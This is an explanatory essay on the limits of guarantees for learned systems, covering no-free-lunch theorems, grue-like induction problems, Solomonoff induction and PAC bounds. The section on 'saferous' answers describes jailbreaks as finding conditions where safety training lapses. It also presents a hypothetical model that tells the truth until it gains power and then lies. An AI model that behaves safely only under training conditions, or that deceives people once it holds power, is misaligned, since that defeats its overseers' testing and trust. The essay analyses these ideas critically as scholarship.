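# Why systems that learn from uncontrolled experience come without guarantees about their outputs

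## What would it mean to guarantee a learned system's outputs?

In machine learning, programs acquire their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written out by programmers. Programmers choose a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training algorithm alters the weights until the formula's outputs fit the examples. The result is a learned system, or model. Learned systems include spam filters, programs that read medical scans, and the large language models behind chatbots, which have billions of weights and learn mostly from text that developers gather from the web.

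Nobody has chosen or checked all of that text. Some people conclude from this that nobody can guarantee what such a system will do unless they control everything it learns from and can predict what that experience will do to it. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "guarantee" means, because the word has several meanings.

### Fitting a model to examples

Take a system that answers medical questions. Its developers collect n questions, x₁ to xₙ, each with an answer, y₁ to yₙ, that doctors have approved. The model is a function f that turns a question into an answer. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each answer, zero if it matches the approved one and more if it does not. Training is a search for weights that make the average penalty small:

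training error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The developers really care about another quantity, the expected error, which is the average penalty over all the questions that patients might send, with common questions counting for more than rare ones. (The probabilities of the different questions are called their distribution.) *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) reserves "training" for lowering the first quantity and "learning" for lowering the expected error. The two often fall together, but a model may memorise its examples and do badly on everything else, and some networks fit their examples perfectly long before they do well on new ones.

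Generalisation is what a learned system does on inputs that were not in its training experience. If a patient asks about a combination of drugs that appears in none of the training examples, the model still returns an answer, because it computes an output for any input. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) points out that deductive logic alone does not establish any relationship between the data a learner has seen and the data it has not, which is the philosophical problem of induction.

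The specification of a hand-written dose calculator, meaning the precise statement of which outputs are acceptable, might be to multiply the child's weight by the dose per kilogram and never return more than the adult maximum. A second programmer can read the code and confirm that the cap applies to every weight, including weights nobody has tried. *The responsibility gap*, Matthias's 2004 article on who answers for the actions of learning machines, describes the traditional programmer as someone who can inspect every statement in the code, find an error and fix it. A trained network has only a large table of numbers that nobody can read in that way, so its makers learn what it does mostly by trying it out.

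Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the guidelines for ordinary aircraft software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. They require a rigorous development process that finds and corrects mistakes, on the view that code is either correct or not. For learned components, Pai expects regulators to ask for numbers as well as a rigorous process.

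### Universal, statistical and relative guarantees

A guarantee, in the sense that matters here, is a proved statement about a system's outputs that somebody can make before the inputs arrive.

A universal guarantee covers every input in a stated set. For the medical system, it might be that no answer to any question recommends more than the maximum daily dose of paracetamol. A single counterexample refutes the guarantee, however rarely anyone asks the question that produces it. The most ambitious universal guarantee would be that f answers every question correctly, which Pai calls perfect generalisation. Proving that would require a full statement of the correct answers, and nobody has one for medical advice. Universal guarantees therefore tend to concern narrower properties that people can write down, such as the dose limit.

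A statistical guarantee concerns an average or a failure rate. Pai defines the failure probability of a model by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs on which it is wrong:

Pr(failure) = Σ 1(f(x) is wrong) × Pr(x)

Here 1(…) equals one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one, and Pr(x) is the probability that input x occurs. Since developers cannot try every input, they estimate this sum from a sample and state how confident they are in the estimate. For example, they might say with 95 percent confidence that at most 2 percent of answers are wrong. Proofs of such bounds usually assume that sampled and future inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution (i.i.d.).

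Even when the assumption holds, a 2 percent limit on errors doesn't restrict which answers are wrong. A service that handles 100,000 questions a day could give 2,000 wrong answers daily and stay within the limit, and all of them might go to people asking about insulin. Matthias dismisses such figures for this reason, writing in a footnote that 97 percent of lifts running within 1 percent of their optimal performance is "not a guarantee against errors of the machine". Such a figure indeed can't rule out an error in the next output, but the word "guarantee" shouldn't require that, because safety engineers routinely work with tolerable failure rates. In Pai's worked example, a neural network in an aircraft braking system has to spot no-entry signs at airports. The safety assessment tolerates the loss of a warning at a rate of one in a thousand flight hours, and after engineers divide up that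 allowance, the learned component may fail about twice in ten thousand flights.

A relative guarantee compares a learner with other methods. Imagine that the medical system finds out after each answer whether it was right, and that ten reference handbooks answer the same questions. A theorem might then establish that

mistakes of the system ≤ mistakes of the best handbook + r

where r, the regret, grows slowly with the number of questions. Ebtekar and colleagues take this as a sensible aim for a general learner: to do not much worse than any method we could plausibly have used, without worrying about a clairvoyant method that nobody could have built. But if the best handbook is wrong half the time, the system may be too, and the theorem still holds. Proofs that a learner will eventually reach its best performance leave a similar gap. Matthias imagines a lift controller whose algorithm provably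 converges to the shortest overall waiting time, and which on its way there strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour.

### A frozen model is a fixed function

Learned systems are predictable in one sense. Once training stops and the weights are frozen, a model without a random element is a fixed function. Pai points out that such a model always gives the same response to an identical input, so it is either always right or always wrong about that input. Chatbots usually do include a random element, since they draw each next word from a set of probabilities, but an operator can switch the randomness off or record the random numbers. Anyone can find out what the frozen medical system will output for a particular question by running it.

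Running a learned system on a question produces one answer. It does not establish that the answer is correct, and it gives no information about questions that nobody has run. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, and although nearly all are gibberish, there are still far too many sensible ones to try. A guarantee would have to be a statement, made beforehand, about inputs that nobody has seen yet.

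*AI and World Models* (2026) goes too far in claiming that no such statement is possible for a neural network. It argues that an arbitrarily small change in the input might change the output completely, so the only way to predict the network's behaviour on a set of inputs is to run it on exactly those inputs, and no deduction can establish a general property across them. But if the last step of a dosing model lowers any figure above the permitted maximum to that maximum, a one-line proof shows that no input can produce a higher figure, whatever the weights are.

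Programs that do not learn can also be hard to predict from their inputs and outputs. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, describes a small program of this kind on the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-digit number and replied with another within two seconds. Its author knew the fixed rule it followed, but Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies alone to predict its response to an untried number.

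The same article distinguishes errors of functioning, in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which the machine works as designed but its output is false. A frozen medical model that recommends a dangerous dose has usually made an error of conclusion, so repairing or duplicating the hardware would not help.

### Lovelace, Turing and Wiener

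The idea that a machine's makers must know what it will do is older than the electronic computer. In 1843, Ada Lovelace warned readers against exaggerating the powers of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" (notes reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology). Later writers turned this into the stronger claim that a machine can do *only* what we order, but Turing noted that Lovelace did not write "only".

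A programmer can know every instruction in a program without knowing everything it will output. If the hardened version of the objection implied that makers can foresee every output, guarantees would be easy to give. Turing first replied that machines "take me by surprise with great frequency", generally because he had been hasty in calculating what to expect. He thought the objection rested on a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, the assumption that someone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at the same moment.

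The second reply was about learning. Turing proposed to build a simple "child machine" and educate it, partly by rewards and punishments, and began by listing what brings an adult human mind to its present state:

- the initial state of the mind, say at birth;
- the education it has received;
- other experience, "not to be described as education".

For a modern model, the initial state corresponds roughly to the network's design and starting weights, and education to the examples and feedback that developers select. Turing's last item is close to uncontrolled experience, such as most of the web text in a language model's training data. He leaves it out a few lines later, when he divides the problem into two parts, the child program and the education process.

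Turing also answered the objection that a machine cannot change its own rules without contradiction. He replied that the rules governing learning stay the same, while the rules that learning changes are more modest and temporary. In modern machine learning, engineers write the training algorithm by hand and can check it against a specification like any other program, but this check does not tell them what weights the algorithm will produce.

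Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", while still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. People who train models can usually predict their behaviour only in part. Turing added that learned processes do not produce complete certainty of result, because if they did they could not be unlearned. This reason is weaker than the claim it supports, since a frozen model applies what it has learned without exception and can still be changed by further training.

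Ten years later Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in organisms and machines), gave a working example of the worry. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejects the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. His evidence was a type of checkers program that scored possible moves by a weighted sum of factors, such as the value of the pieces and their mobility. From time to time the program went over the record of past games and adjusted the weights to favour whatever had gone with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, such machines could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers, and that their tactics may be quite unforeseen. He accepted that people might well come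 to understand a machine's methods eventually, but possibly long after the machine had acted.

The computer scientist Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program of this kind, disagreed with Wiener in print a few months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* records his reply that, barring malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and that any intentions the machine seems to have come from the programmer. Yet Samuel's own paper on the program reports that it could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better than its author, given the rules of the game, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of possibly relevant factors. Samuel was right that the program and its games determined every move, but Wiener's point was that nobody could foresee those moves, and a guarantee requires some kind of foresight.

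### The claim in premises

Matthias came closest to the modern form of the claim, arguing that the programmer of a learning machine gives up part of the control over it to its operating environment. With many users and situations, "it will typically not be possible to predict or control" that influence. Matthias concluded that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what such a machine does. More recently, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that a low training error does not guarantee good performance once the data in use come from a different distribution. This is standard statistics and does not depend on their much more contentious thesis that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible.

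Set out in steps, the claim about guarantees runs as follows.

1. A learned system's outputs depend on its weights, and its training experience shaped the weights.
2. In use the system will meet inputs that were not in that experience. It will extend the patterns it found, and the examples alone do not settle how.
3. To guarantee its outputs on such inputs, somebody must know beforehand what the training experience did to the system.
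4. Nobody can know this without controlling all of the experience and being able to predict its effects.
5. For systems that learn from uncontrolled experience, nobody meets both conditions.
6. Therefore nobody can guarantee the future outputs of those systems.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is much less secure because it assumes that we can know a system's behaviour only by knowing its history. Medical boards license doctors by examining them, without a record of everything they have read, and the result is closer to a statistical guarantee than a universal one. The argument's strength may therefore depend on the kind of guarantee. It is most plausible for a universal guarantee of correct answers and least plausible for a failure rate measured on the finished system.

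The claim also has two readings that people often confuse. The first is that control and predictability are necessary, so a system can have a guarantee only if somebody controlled its experience and could predict the effects. The argument above needs this reading, and a single system with uncontrolled training and a proved property would refute it. The second is that they are sufficient, so a developer who controlled all the data and could predict their effects would have a guarantee. Whether this is true depends largely on how detailed the predictions are. A developer who could forecast every output would only have to compare the forecasts with the specification, though the comparison might show that some outputs are unacceptable. If the developer could forecast only the average score, they still could not promise that the next patient will get a safe answer. Controlling the data without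 being able to predict their effects would not provide even that average. Samuel supplied the rules, the direction and the list of factors, and still ended up with a program that could beat him.

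## Why do past examples not settle future outputs?

The second premise of the argument is that examples alone do not determine how a learner will extend them. Philosophers have argued about this since the eighteenth century, and computer scientists proved a mathematical version in the 1990s.

### Hume and Goodman

David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. In a passage quoted in *Limitations*, a section of an online AI textbook, he wrote that however often we have seen two things go together, we have "no reason to draw any inference concerning any object beyond those" we have experienced. We cannot get a reason from logic, because the sun could fail to rise tomorrow without contradicting the fact that it has risen every day so far. We cannot get one from experience either, because the past success of such inferences is evidence for future ones only if the future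 resembles the past, which is what we were trying to show.

In 1954 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman added a second difficulty. Even if past patterns continue, we still have to choose which pattern to extend. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and observed before some future time t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we extend the first pattern, we expect emeralds dug up after t to be green, but if we extend the second, we expect them to be blue. According to Scorzato, this differs from Hume's problem because Goodman accepts that we can't justify our expectations about the future, and asks why we treat "all emeralds are green" as a legitimate conjecture when "all emeralds are grue" has the same evidence behind it.

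### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert expressed these doubts mathematically in what became known as the no-free-lunch theorems. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate the theorems with a learner who guesses each morning whether today's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days, there are 2³ = 8 possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 possible learning methods, since a method has to give one of two guesses after each of seven possible records (one empty, two of one day and four of two days).

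The method that always guesses "tasty" is right every day in one of the eight possible histories and wrong every day in another. It makes one mistake in three of the others and two mistakes in the remaining three. The other 127 methods have the same tally, including those that predict tomorrow will be the opposite of today. They differ only in which histories they predict well. If all eight histories are equally probable, every method is wrong half the time on average, which is no better than tossing a coin.

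The general proof needs only counting. Ebtekar and colleagues suppose that there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and that a learner sees the correct output for m of the inputs. A rule that fits these examples can still take any of the k values at each of the n − m unseen inputs:

rules that fit the examples = kⁿ⁻ᵐ

Now pick one unseen input and fix the output there. The rule remains free at the other n − m − 1 unseen inputs:

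rules that fit and give that output = kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹

Dividing the second number by the first gives 1/k. Whatever output the learner chooses for the unseen input, one in k of the rules that fit the examples agree with it, and no use of the examples can improve this fraction.

The proof does not depend on where the m examples came from. If doctors chose and checked every example, exactly as many rules would fit those examples as would fit the same number of correct examples gathered from the web. The theorem therefore applies to both controlled and uncontrolled experience, unless the examples cover every input.

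### A function on nineteen values

Ebtekar and colleagues give a small example. The inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around so that 0 follows 18. A learner sees that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict the output for 0.

Sixteen inputs remain unseen, so 19¹⁶ rules fit the examples, about 288 quintillion. For each possible output at 0 there are 19¹⁵ of them, about 15 quintillion. Most people would guess the identity, f₁(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. But consider

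f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

At 4, 8 and 11, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and f₂ agrees with f₁. At 0, the product is −352, which is 9 modulo 19. The cubic f₂ therefore fits the examples as well as the identity f₁ does, but at 0 it predicts 9 where the identity predicts 0.

Neither the three examples nor the size of a hypothesis class, meaning the set of rules a learner chooses from, can show whether f₂ is the true rule. A large class can fit three examples by accident, and learning theory favours small ones. There are 130,321 cubics of the same kind as f₂ and only 361 straight lines. But Ebtekar and colleagues construct another class that contains f₂ and has exactly 361 members, by fixing the first two terms of the cubic at x³ − 4x² and letting only the rest vary. This class is rigged, since they chose the fixed terms after seeing the examples. Yet if the true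 rule happens to be f₂, the rigged class does well and the straight lines do badly.

The learner favours the straight lines because of an inductive bias, a preference it brings to the examples. A preference for low-degree polynomials is reasonable in many problems but not all. For example, the rule "round down to a multiple of ten" is easy to state, but low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

### Learning the bias from experience

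The counting argument also applies to learning which bias to use, so the success of simple rules on past problems is not by itself a reason to expect them to work on the next one. Treat each past problem as a single example whose output is the whole function that solved it. There are kⁿ such functions. After any number of solved problems, each function is the answer to the next one in the same number of possible continuations. Ebtekar and colleagues call this the meta-no-free-lunch result.

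A toy version of evolution illustrates this. In an infinite population, each creature is born with some function from the nineteen numbers to themselves. Each day the creatures receive one number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number unchanged. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, so all the survivors have the right outputs for those three. On the fourth day the number is 0. If the population began with every function in equal proportion, one survivor in nineteen lives through the fourth day, the same proportion that would have passed without any earlier selection. Real evolution has done much better, but it presumably did not start from a uniform population, because some molecular arrangements arise far more often than others.

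A scientist who compares learning methods faces the same difficulty. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out that a scientist with a fixed set of favourite algorithms and a fixed way of choosing among them is, formally, one more learning algorithm. The standard way of choosing is cross-validation, which hides part of the data and picks the method that predicts the hidden part best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that, on Wolpert's interpretation, cross-validation is no more justified than anti-cross-validation, which picks the method that predicts the hidden part worst.

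### "Saferous" answers

Ebtekar and colleagues apply Goodman's riddle to AI safety by coining the word "saferous". Let E be any condition that holds throughout training but stops holding once the system is in use. An answer is saferous if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. For the medical system in the previous section, E might be that the question concerns a drug that was already on the market when the doctors approved the answers. Every approved answer is then both safe and saferous. Training the system to be saferous would therefore use the same procedure and data as training it to be safe, which is what the developers believe they are doing.

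Conditions like E matter in practice. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that most jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a language model's safety training, amount to finding such a condition. A model may refuse a dangerous request in every form its training covered but comply when the request takes another form. In that case, it has learned something narrower than "be safe". Still, not every imaginable saferous rule is a serious possibility.

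In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) applies the riddle to model testing. He compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both rules fit all the same data until that moment, so no test before then could tell them apart. That date has passed, but the same argument works with a later one. The example is less artificial than grue in one respect, because nobody can safely test how a model behaves when it has power over humanity. Researchers can have a model simulate control of critical infrastructure, but they then have to assume that it would behave the same way if the control were real.

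Arvan thinks that studying the network's internal workings does not help, because that evidence also comes from a tiny part of the situations the model could meet. Arvan thinks that giving the model a better goal, such as doing what people prefer, does not help either, because the model could have learned a misaligned interpretation of that goal too. Arvan concludes that alignment, the effort to make AI behaviour follow human values, is a fool's errand.

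Arvan's argument shows that test results alone can't prove a universal guarantee about untested inputs, but its larger conclusion doesn't follow. By the same reasoning, a bridge might stop obeying the known laws of mechanics next March, yet we don't consider bridge-building futile. The reasoning also undermines Arvan's own remedy of managing AI as we manage people, with policing and incentives. Incentives work only if we can predict how those subject to them will respond, and our evidence for that is also finite. Arvan further claims that if models were misaligned we would *probably* find out too late, because infinitely many misaligned goals fit any set of test results. But infinitely many aligned goals fit them too, as Arvan says, and counting the goals doesn't provide the weighting that a probability requires.

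Developers who rely on ordinary test scores also make an induction. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, distinguish two steps. The model generalises from its training examples, and people then infer that the conditions of use will resemble the conditions of the test. The measured accuracy carries over to use only if the second inference is sound. Developers cannot justify this inference by assuming that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the test inputs, because that assumption is also a claim about inputs nobody has observed.

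### Real problems have structure

Most replies to the no-free-lunch theorems begin with the average behind the claim that all methods do equally well. That average gives every possible rule the same weight, and nearly all of those rules have no pattern. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who described a universe with such weights as one in which learning is impossible. However many examples we have seen there, they don't help us predict the next label. The textbook *Limitations* argues that since we can learn, the world cannot be random in this way.

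Wolpert agreed that real problems are not uniformly distributed and that some algorithms therefore do better in the real world. But he argued that people who use an algorithm have no formal justification for it unless they can show that the actual distribution of problems suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must also justify both the uniform weights and the idea that any distribution governs which problems the world presents, and that nobody has to refute these assumptions while they remain unsupported.

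This seems right, and it refutes the conclusion that all learning methods are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker claim that doesn't rely on an average: for every method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. The structure of the world explains why our learners so often avoid the situations in which they do badly. It doesn't guarantee that they will keep avoiding them, because Hume's question was about the future and all our evidence for that structure comes from the past.

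### Networks and simple functions

Another reply is based on the learner instead of the world, and it has to explain why neural networks tend to learn rules like f₁. It isn't enough that large networks can approximate practically any function, because a system that can fit anything can fit f₂ as easily as f₁. Ebtekar and colleagues also reject this theorem as an explanation of why networks work, though it is sometimes offered as one, because histograms can approximate practically any function too.

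Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same function, and part of the answer may be that simple functions have more of these settings than complex ones. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that in wide networks a disproportionately large share of the settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Someone who tried random settings until one fitted the examples would therefore be more likely to find one of these simpler functions than if every fitting function were equally likely. It is not yet known whether this bias extends to everything that a short program can compute, or how it affects practical training methods.

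A bias of this kind is good news for anyone worried about arbitrary rules with dates in them. The 288 quintillion candidates no longer stand on an equal footing, and a network has some tendency to pass over a rule that needs an extra clause. But simplicity depends on the language in which we describe the rules. *Limitations* gives an example with three yes-or-no features, x, y and z. Define three new features:

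- a is true when an odd number of x, y and z are true;
- b is true when exactly one of x and y is true;
- c is true when exactly one of y and z is true.

The rule "an odd number of x, y and z are true" takes a large decision tree to express in the old features, but in the new ones it is simply a. Likewise, "an odd number of a, b and c are true" is awkward to express in the new features, but in the old ones it is simply y. Both sets describe the same eight cases, so there is no logical reason to prefer either as a starting point. The textbook treats this as a minor problem because languages and data formats have developed to be useful. Some learning algorithms work well on a picture stored as a grid of pixels but may fail on the same picture in another format.

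Even when everyone agrees which rule is simple, it may not be the one the developers wanted. Some image classifiers tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If nearly all the photographs of water birds show water, this rule is simple and fits them well, but it fails on a duck in a field. Experiments have found many such cases. In the same way, "refuse requests that look like the ones in training" could be simpler for a network to compute than "refuse dangerous requests". Developers can't tell from a preference for simplicity alone which of the two rules their model has learned.

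### Solomonoff induction

The most ambitious reply makes the preference for simplicity completely general. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor, now called Solomonoff induction, that combines the forecasts of all possible computer programs and gives shorter ones more weight. Its guarantee follows from a short calculation.

Suppose that a predictor assigns probability ν(x) to a whole sequence of observations x. Its loss on the sequence is log₂(1/ν(x)), measured in bits. A predictor that gives every outcome a 50 percent chance loses one bit per outcome, and one that is certain and right loses nothing. Now mix many predictors, giving the i-th a weight wᵢ. The mixture assigns x a probability of at least wᵢ × νᵢ(x), since the other terms in the sum cannot be negative. Taking logarithms,

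loss of the mixture ≤ loss of predictor i + log₂(1/wᵢ)

If a program of 100 bits has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits more than that program's, however long the sequence is. This bound holds for every sequence, including one chosen by an adversary, so it doesn't assume that the world is orderly.

Ebtekar and colleagues refine this by giving the predictor access to everything its users already have, such as a snapshot of the web. They prove that its regret, the extra loss compared with a rival, is at most a small constant plus the information that the rival's code contains about the data beyond what was in the snapshot. So a rival can do much better only if its code already contains a lot of that information. A program that contains next year's sports results would beat Solomonoff induction at predicting them, but nobody can write that program today. Ebtekar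 and colleagues also prove that no short program can reliably generate such information, even using random numbers. In the nineteen-value case, a simple method can settle on the identity after the first example, but one that settles on f₂ that early would need the later examples built into it.

This relative guarantee is strong, but the predictor can still fail badly at a particular moment. After a very long run of zeros, Solomonoff induction gives almost no probability to a one. If a one comes next, the prediction is badly wrong, but the guarantee still holds because no available rival could have predicted when the change would come. The predictor would fail in the same way on a saferous rule whose condition lapses at an unforeseeable time.

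The bound also concerns only probabilities and does not carry over to a system that must commit to one answer. For any such system, someone can construct a sequence of zeros and ones on which every guess is wrong, even though one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time. No computer can run Solomonoff induction either, because that would require solving the halting problem, which means determining which programs eventually stop. Ebtekar and colleagues see preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it, and other researchers have trained networks on the output of random programs to imitate it. But the theorem about nineteen values applies to those networks too. Their training data still permit any behaviour on unseen inputs, so their success there must depend partly on biases they had before training.

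A more modest method of the same type does run on a computer. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz proposed "meta-induction", which averages the predictions of several methods and gives more weight to those with better records. Spelda and Stritecky set out its guarantee. With m methods and n completed rounds, its success rate is below that of the best method by at most

1.78 × √(ln m / n)

With ten methods, this is about 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and less than one point after 100,000. The approach requires no assumptions about how the world behaves, but the loss must have a suitable mathematical form and someone must supply the true outcome after every round. Spelda and Stritecky recommend it because we can show that it is optimal among the available methods without showing that any of them is reliable, though a patient would want a reliable method.

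### Guarantees relative to a hypothesis class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the sceptical reading starts from the mistaken assumption that a learning algorithm takes in only data. Many standard algorithms also need a hypothesis class or some other statement of the user's assumptions. Someone who wants to fit straight lines, for example, has to tell the algorithm to use straight lines. Given that choice, we can often prove that the algorithm makes good use of the data. By this standard, picking the line with the fewest errors on the examples is provably better than picking the one with the most, and cross-validation is provably better than anti-cross-validation.

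Hume supposed that all inductive reasoning relies on one very broad assumption, the uniformity of nature. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that every induction relies on some assumption, but not necessarily the same one. An engineer who predicts how a beam will bend assumes something about steel and doesn't need a theory about the whole universe. People can at least discuss and check such local assumptions, and this is how justification usually works in science.

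The engineer can say only that the method will do well if the true rule lies in or near the chosen class. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states that a method can be justified relative to a class, but that no class has an absolute justification. Checking the assumption about the true rule takes further evidence, which brings further assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this regress remains. The condition may be quite believable for a specialised system, but it is harder to state for a chatbot, whose users can ask about anything.

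### Learners in practice

None of these results implies that real learners fail often. Wolpert stressed that he was not claiming that algorithms are equivalent "in practice, in the real world". Almost all of the 288 quintillion rules are patternless, and nobody trains a model to predict something patternless, so an average over all the rules does not show how often a medical model will be wrong. Finding that out requires measuring the model's errors on medical questions.

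The theorems also don't imply that a model's outputs are random. A frozen model that has learned the identity function will output 0 for the input 0 every time, whatever the true rule is. The three examples don't determine the correct answer, but the model's answer depends on those examples, its learning algorithm, its starting weights and any random choices made in training.

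## What does learning theory guarantee?

Statistical learning theory gives conditions under which a model's training error is statistically guaranteed to be close to its expected error. Most of its results assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).

### Probably approximately correct learning

The modern theory began when Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, defined what it means for a machine to be able to learn a class of rules from examples in a reasonable time. Under this definition, a class is learnable if some algorithm, with high probability, finds a rule that is wrong on only a small fraction of inputs. The algorithm must succeed whichever rule in the class is the true one, and whatever the distribution of the examples. Users can set the probability and the fraction as strictly as they like if they supply enough examples and computing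 time.

This is now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. "Probably" allows for an unlucky sample, and "approximately" allows for the errors that remain even when the sample is good.

Valiant illustrates the idea with an urn that holds very many marbles of S types. We draw marbles at random and want the types we have seen to make up at least 99 percent of the urn. Valiant proves that 200 × (S + ln 100) draws are enough to succeed with 99 percent probability. For ten types that is about 2,900 draws, however common or rare each type is. We may never see a type that makes up one marble in a million, but missing it barely reduces the share of the urn that the types we have seen make up.

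In Valiant's model, the distribution of examples is "determined arbitrarily by nature", and nobody has to choose it or know what it is. The model only requires that the learner's examples come from the same distribution as its later inputs.

The guarantee therefore does not cover inputs that this source rarely or never produces. Valiant imagines a robot that can recognise elephants and teaches other robots by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears. Afterwards the robots will agree about nearly all the animals they are likely to meet. They may disagree about strange cases that never come up, and Valiant regards their behaviour on such "unnatural inputs" as irrelevant.

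Not every class is learnable in this sense, even with plenty of examples. A good cipher is easy to compute with the key, but a machine that could learn the rule from examples of messages and their encrypted versions would break the cipher. Valiant took the existence of good ciphers as evidence that some rules are easy to follow but infeasible to learn.

### A bound for a finite hypothesis class

The simplest PAC guarantee applies to a hypothesis class with a finite number of rules, N. Its proof takes two steps.

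Start with a single rule h that somebody fixed before collecting any examples. Let R(h) be its expected error, also called its true error, and let R̂(h) be its training error on m examples. Both are now simply rates of wrong answers. If the examples are i.i.d., checking the rule against them is like tossing a biased coin m times. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how misleading the tosses can be:

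Pr(R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2mt²)

With 10,000 examples, the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by two percentage points or more is at most exp(−8), about one in 3,000.

A training algorithm selects a model for doing well on the training examples, so a lucky score on them is much more likely than it would be for a rule fixed beforehand. If one person tosses a fair coin ten times, the chance of ten heads is one in 1,024. If a thousand people do it, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one of them gets ten heads, and anyone searching for the best coin-tosser will pick that person.

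The second step deals with selection through the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. For N rules,

Pr(some rule has R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t) ≤ N × exp(−2mt²)

Call the failure probability that we are willing to accept δ. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives

t = √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

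R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Since this holds for all the rules at once, it holds for whichever one the training algorithm picks, however the algorithm works.

The result is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because it limits only the gap between the two errors, and both can still be large. If the class contains no good rule, the training error will be high, and so will the bound on the error for new examples. In the example with nineteen values, the 361 straight lines and the 361 rigged cubics have the same bound on the gap, provided somebody fixes the class before seeing the examples. With three examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a bound of 1.2. This is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1, and three examples are too few to give a useful bound here.

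The union bound fails for infinite classes, such as all the intervals on a line. Whether such a class is learnable depends on how flexibly it can label a set of points. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because an interval can contain both of any two points, neither, or either one alone, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989) that, ignoring computing time, a class is learnable for every distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

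One example is learning what counts as a "medium build" in men, defined by a range of heights and a range of weights. These rules are rectangles on a chart of height against weight, and their VC dimension is 4. The general theorem requires about 5,100 examples to guarantee an error of at most 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, but a direct argument about rectangles shows that 351 are enough. Bounds that cover a whole family of problems are often this loose, so a weak bound doesn't show that a model generalises badly.

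### Counting bits

The formula with ln N treats all N rules alike. A more useful version gives some rules a larger share of the failure probability than others. Suppose we fix, before seeing the examples, a code that writes each rule as a string of zeros and ones, and that no rule's string is the beginning of another's. If a rule takes C bits, we allow it a failure probability of δ × 2⁻ᶜ. For a code of this kind these shares add up to at most δ, even when there are infinitely many rules. Setting exp(−2mt²) equal to the rule's share and solving for t gives

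gap ≤ √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Solomonoff induction uses the same weights, but its guarantee is about how one predictor performs relative to others, and it requires no assumption about where the data come from. Here the i.i.d. assumption makes it possible to limit the error itself.

With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, a model described in 1,000 bits has a gap of at most 0.19. If it is wrong on 5 percent of its examples, it is wrong on at most 24 percent of new inputs. With 100,000 examples, the limit on the gap falls to 0.06. For a network with a billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, 10,000 examples give a limit of 745, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. Lowering that limit to 0.1 would take more than 550 billion examples.

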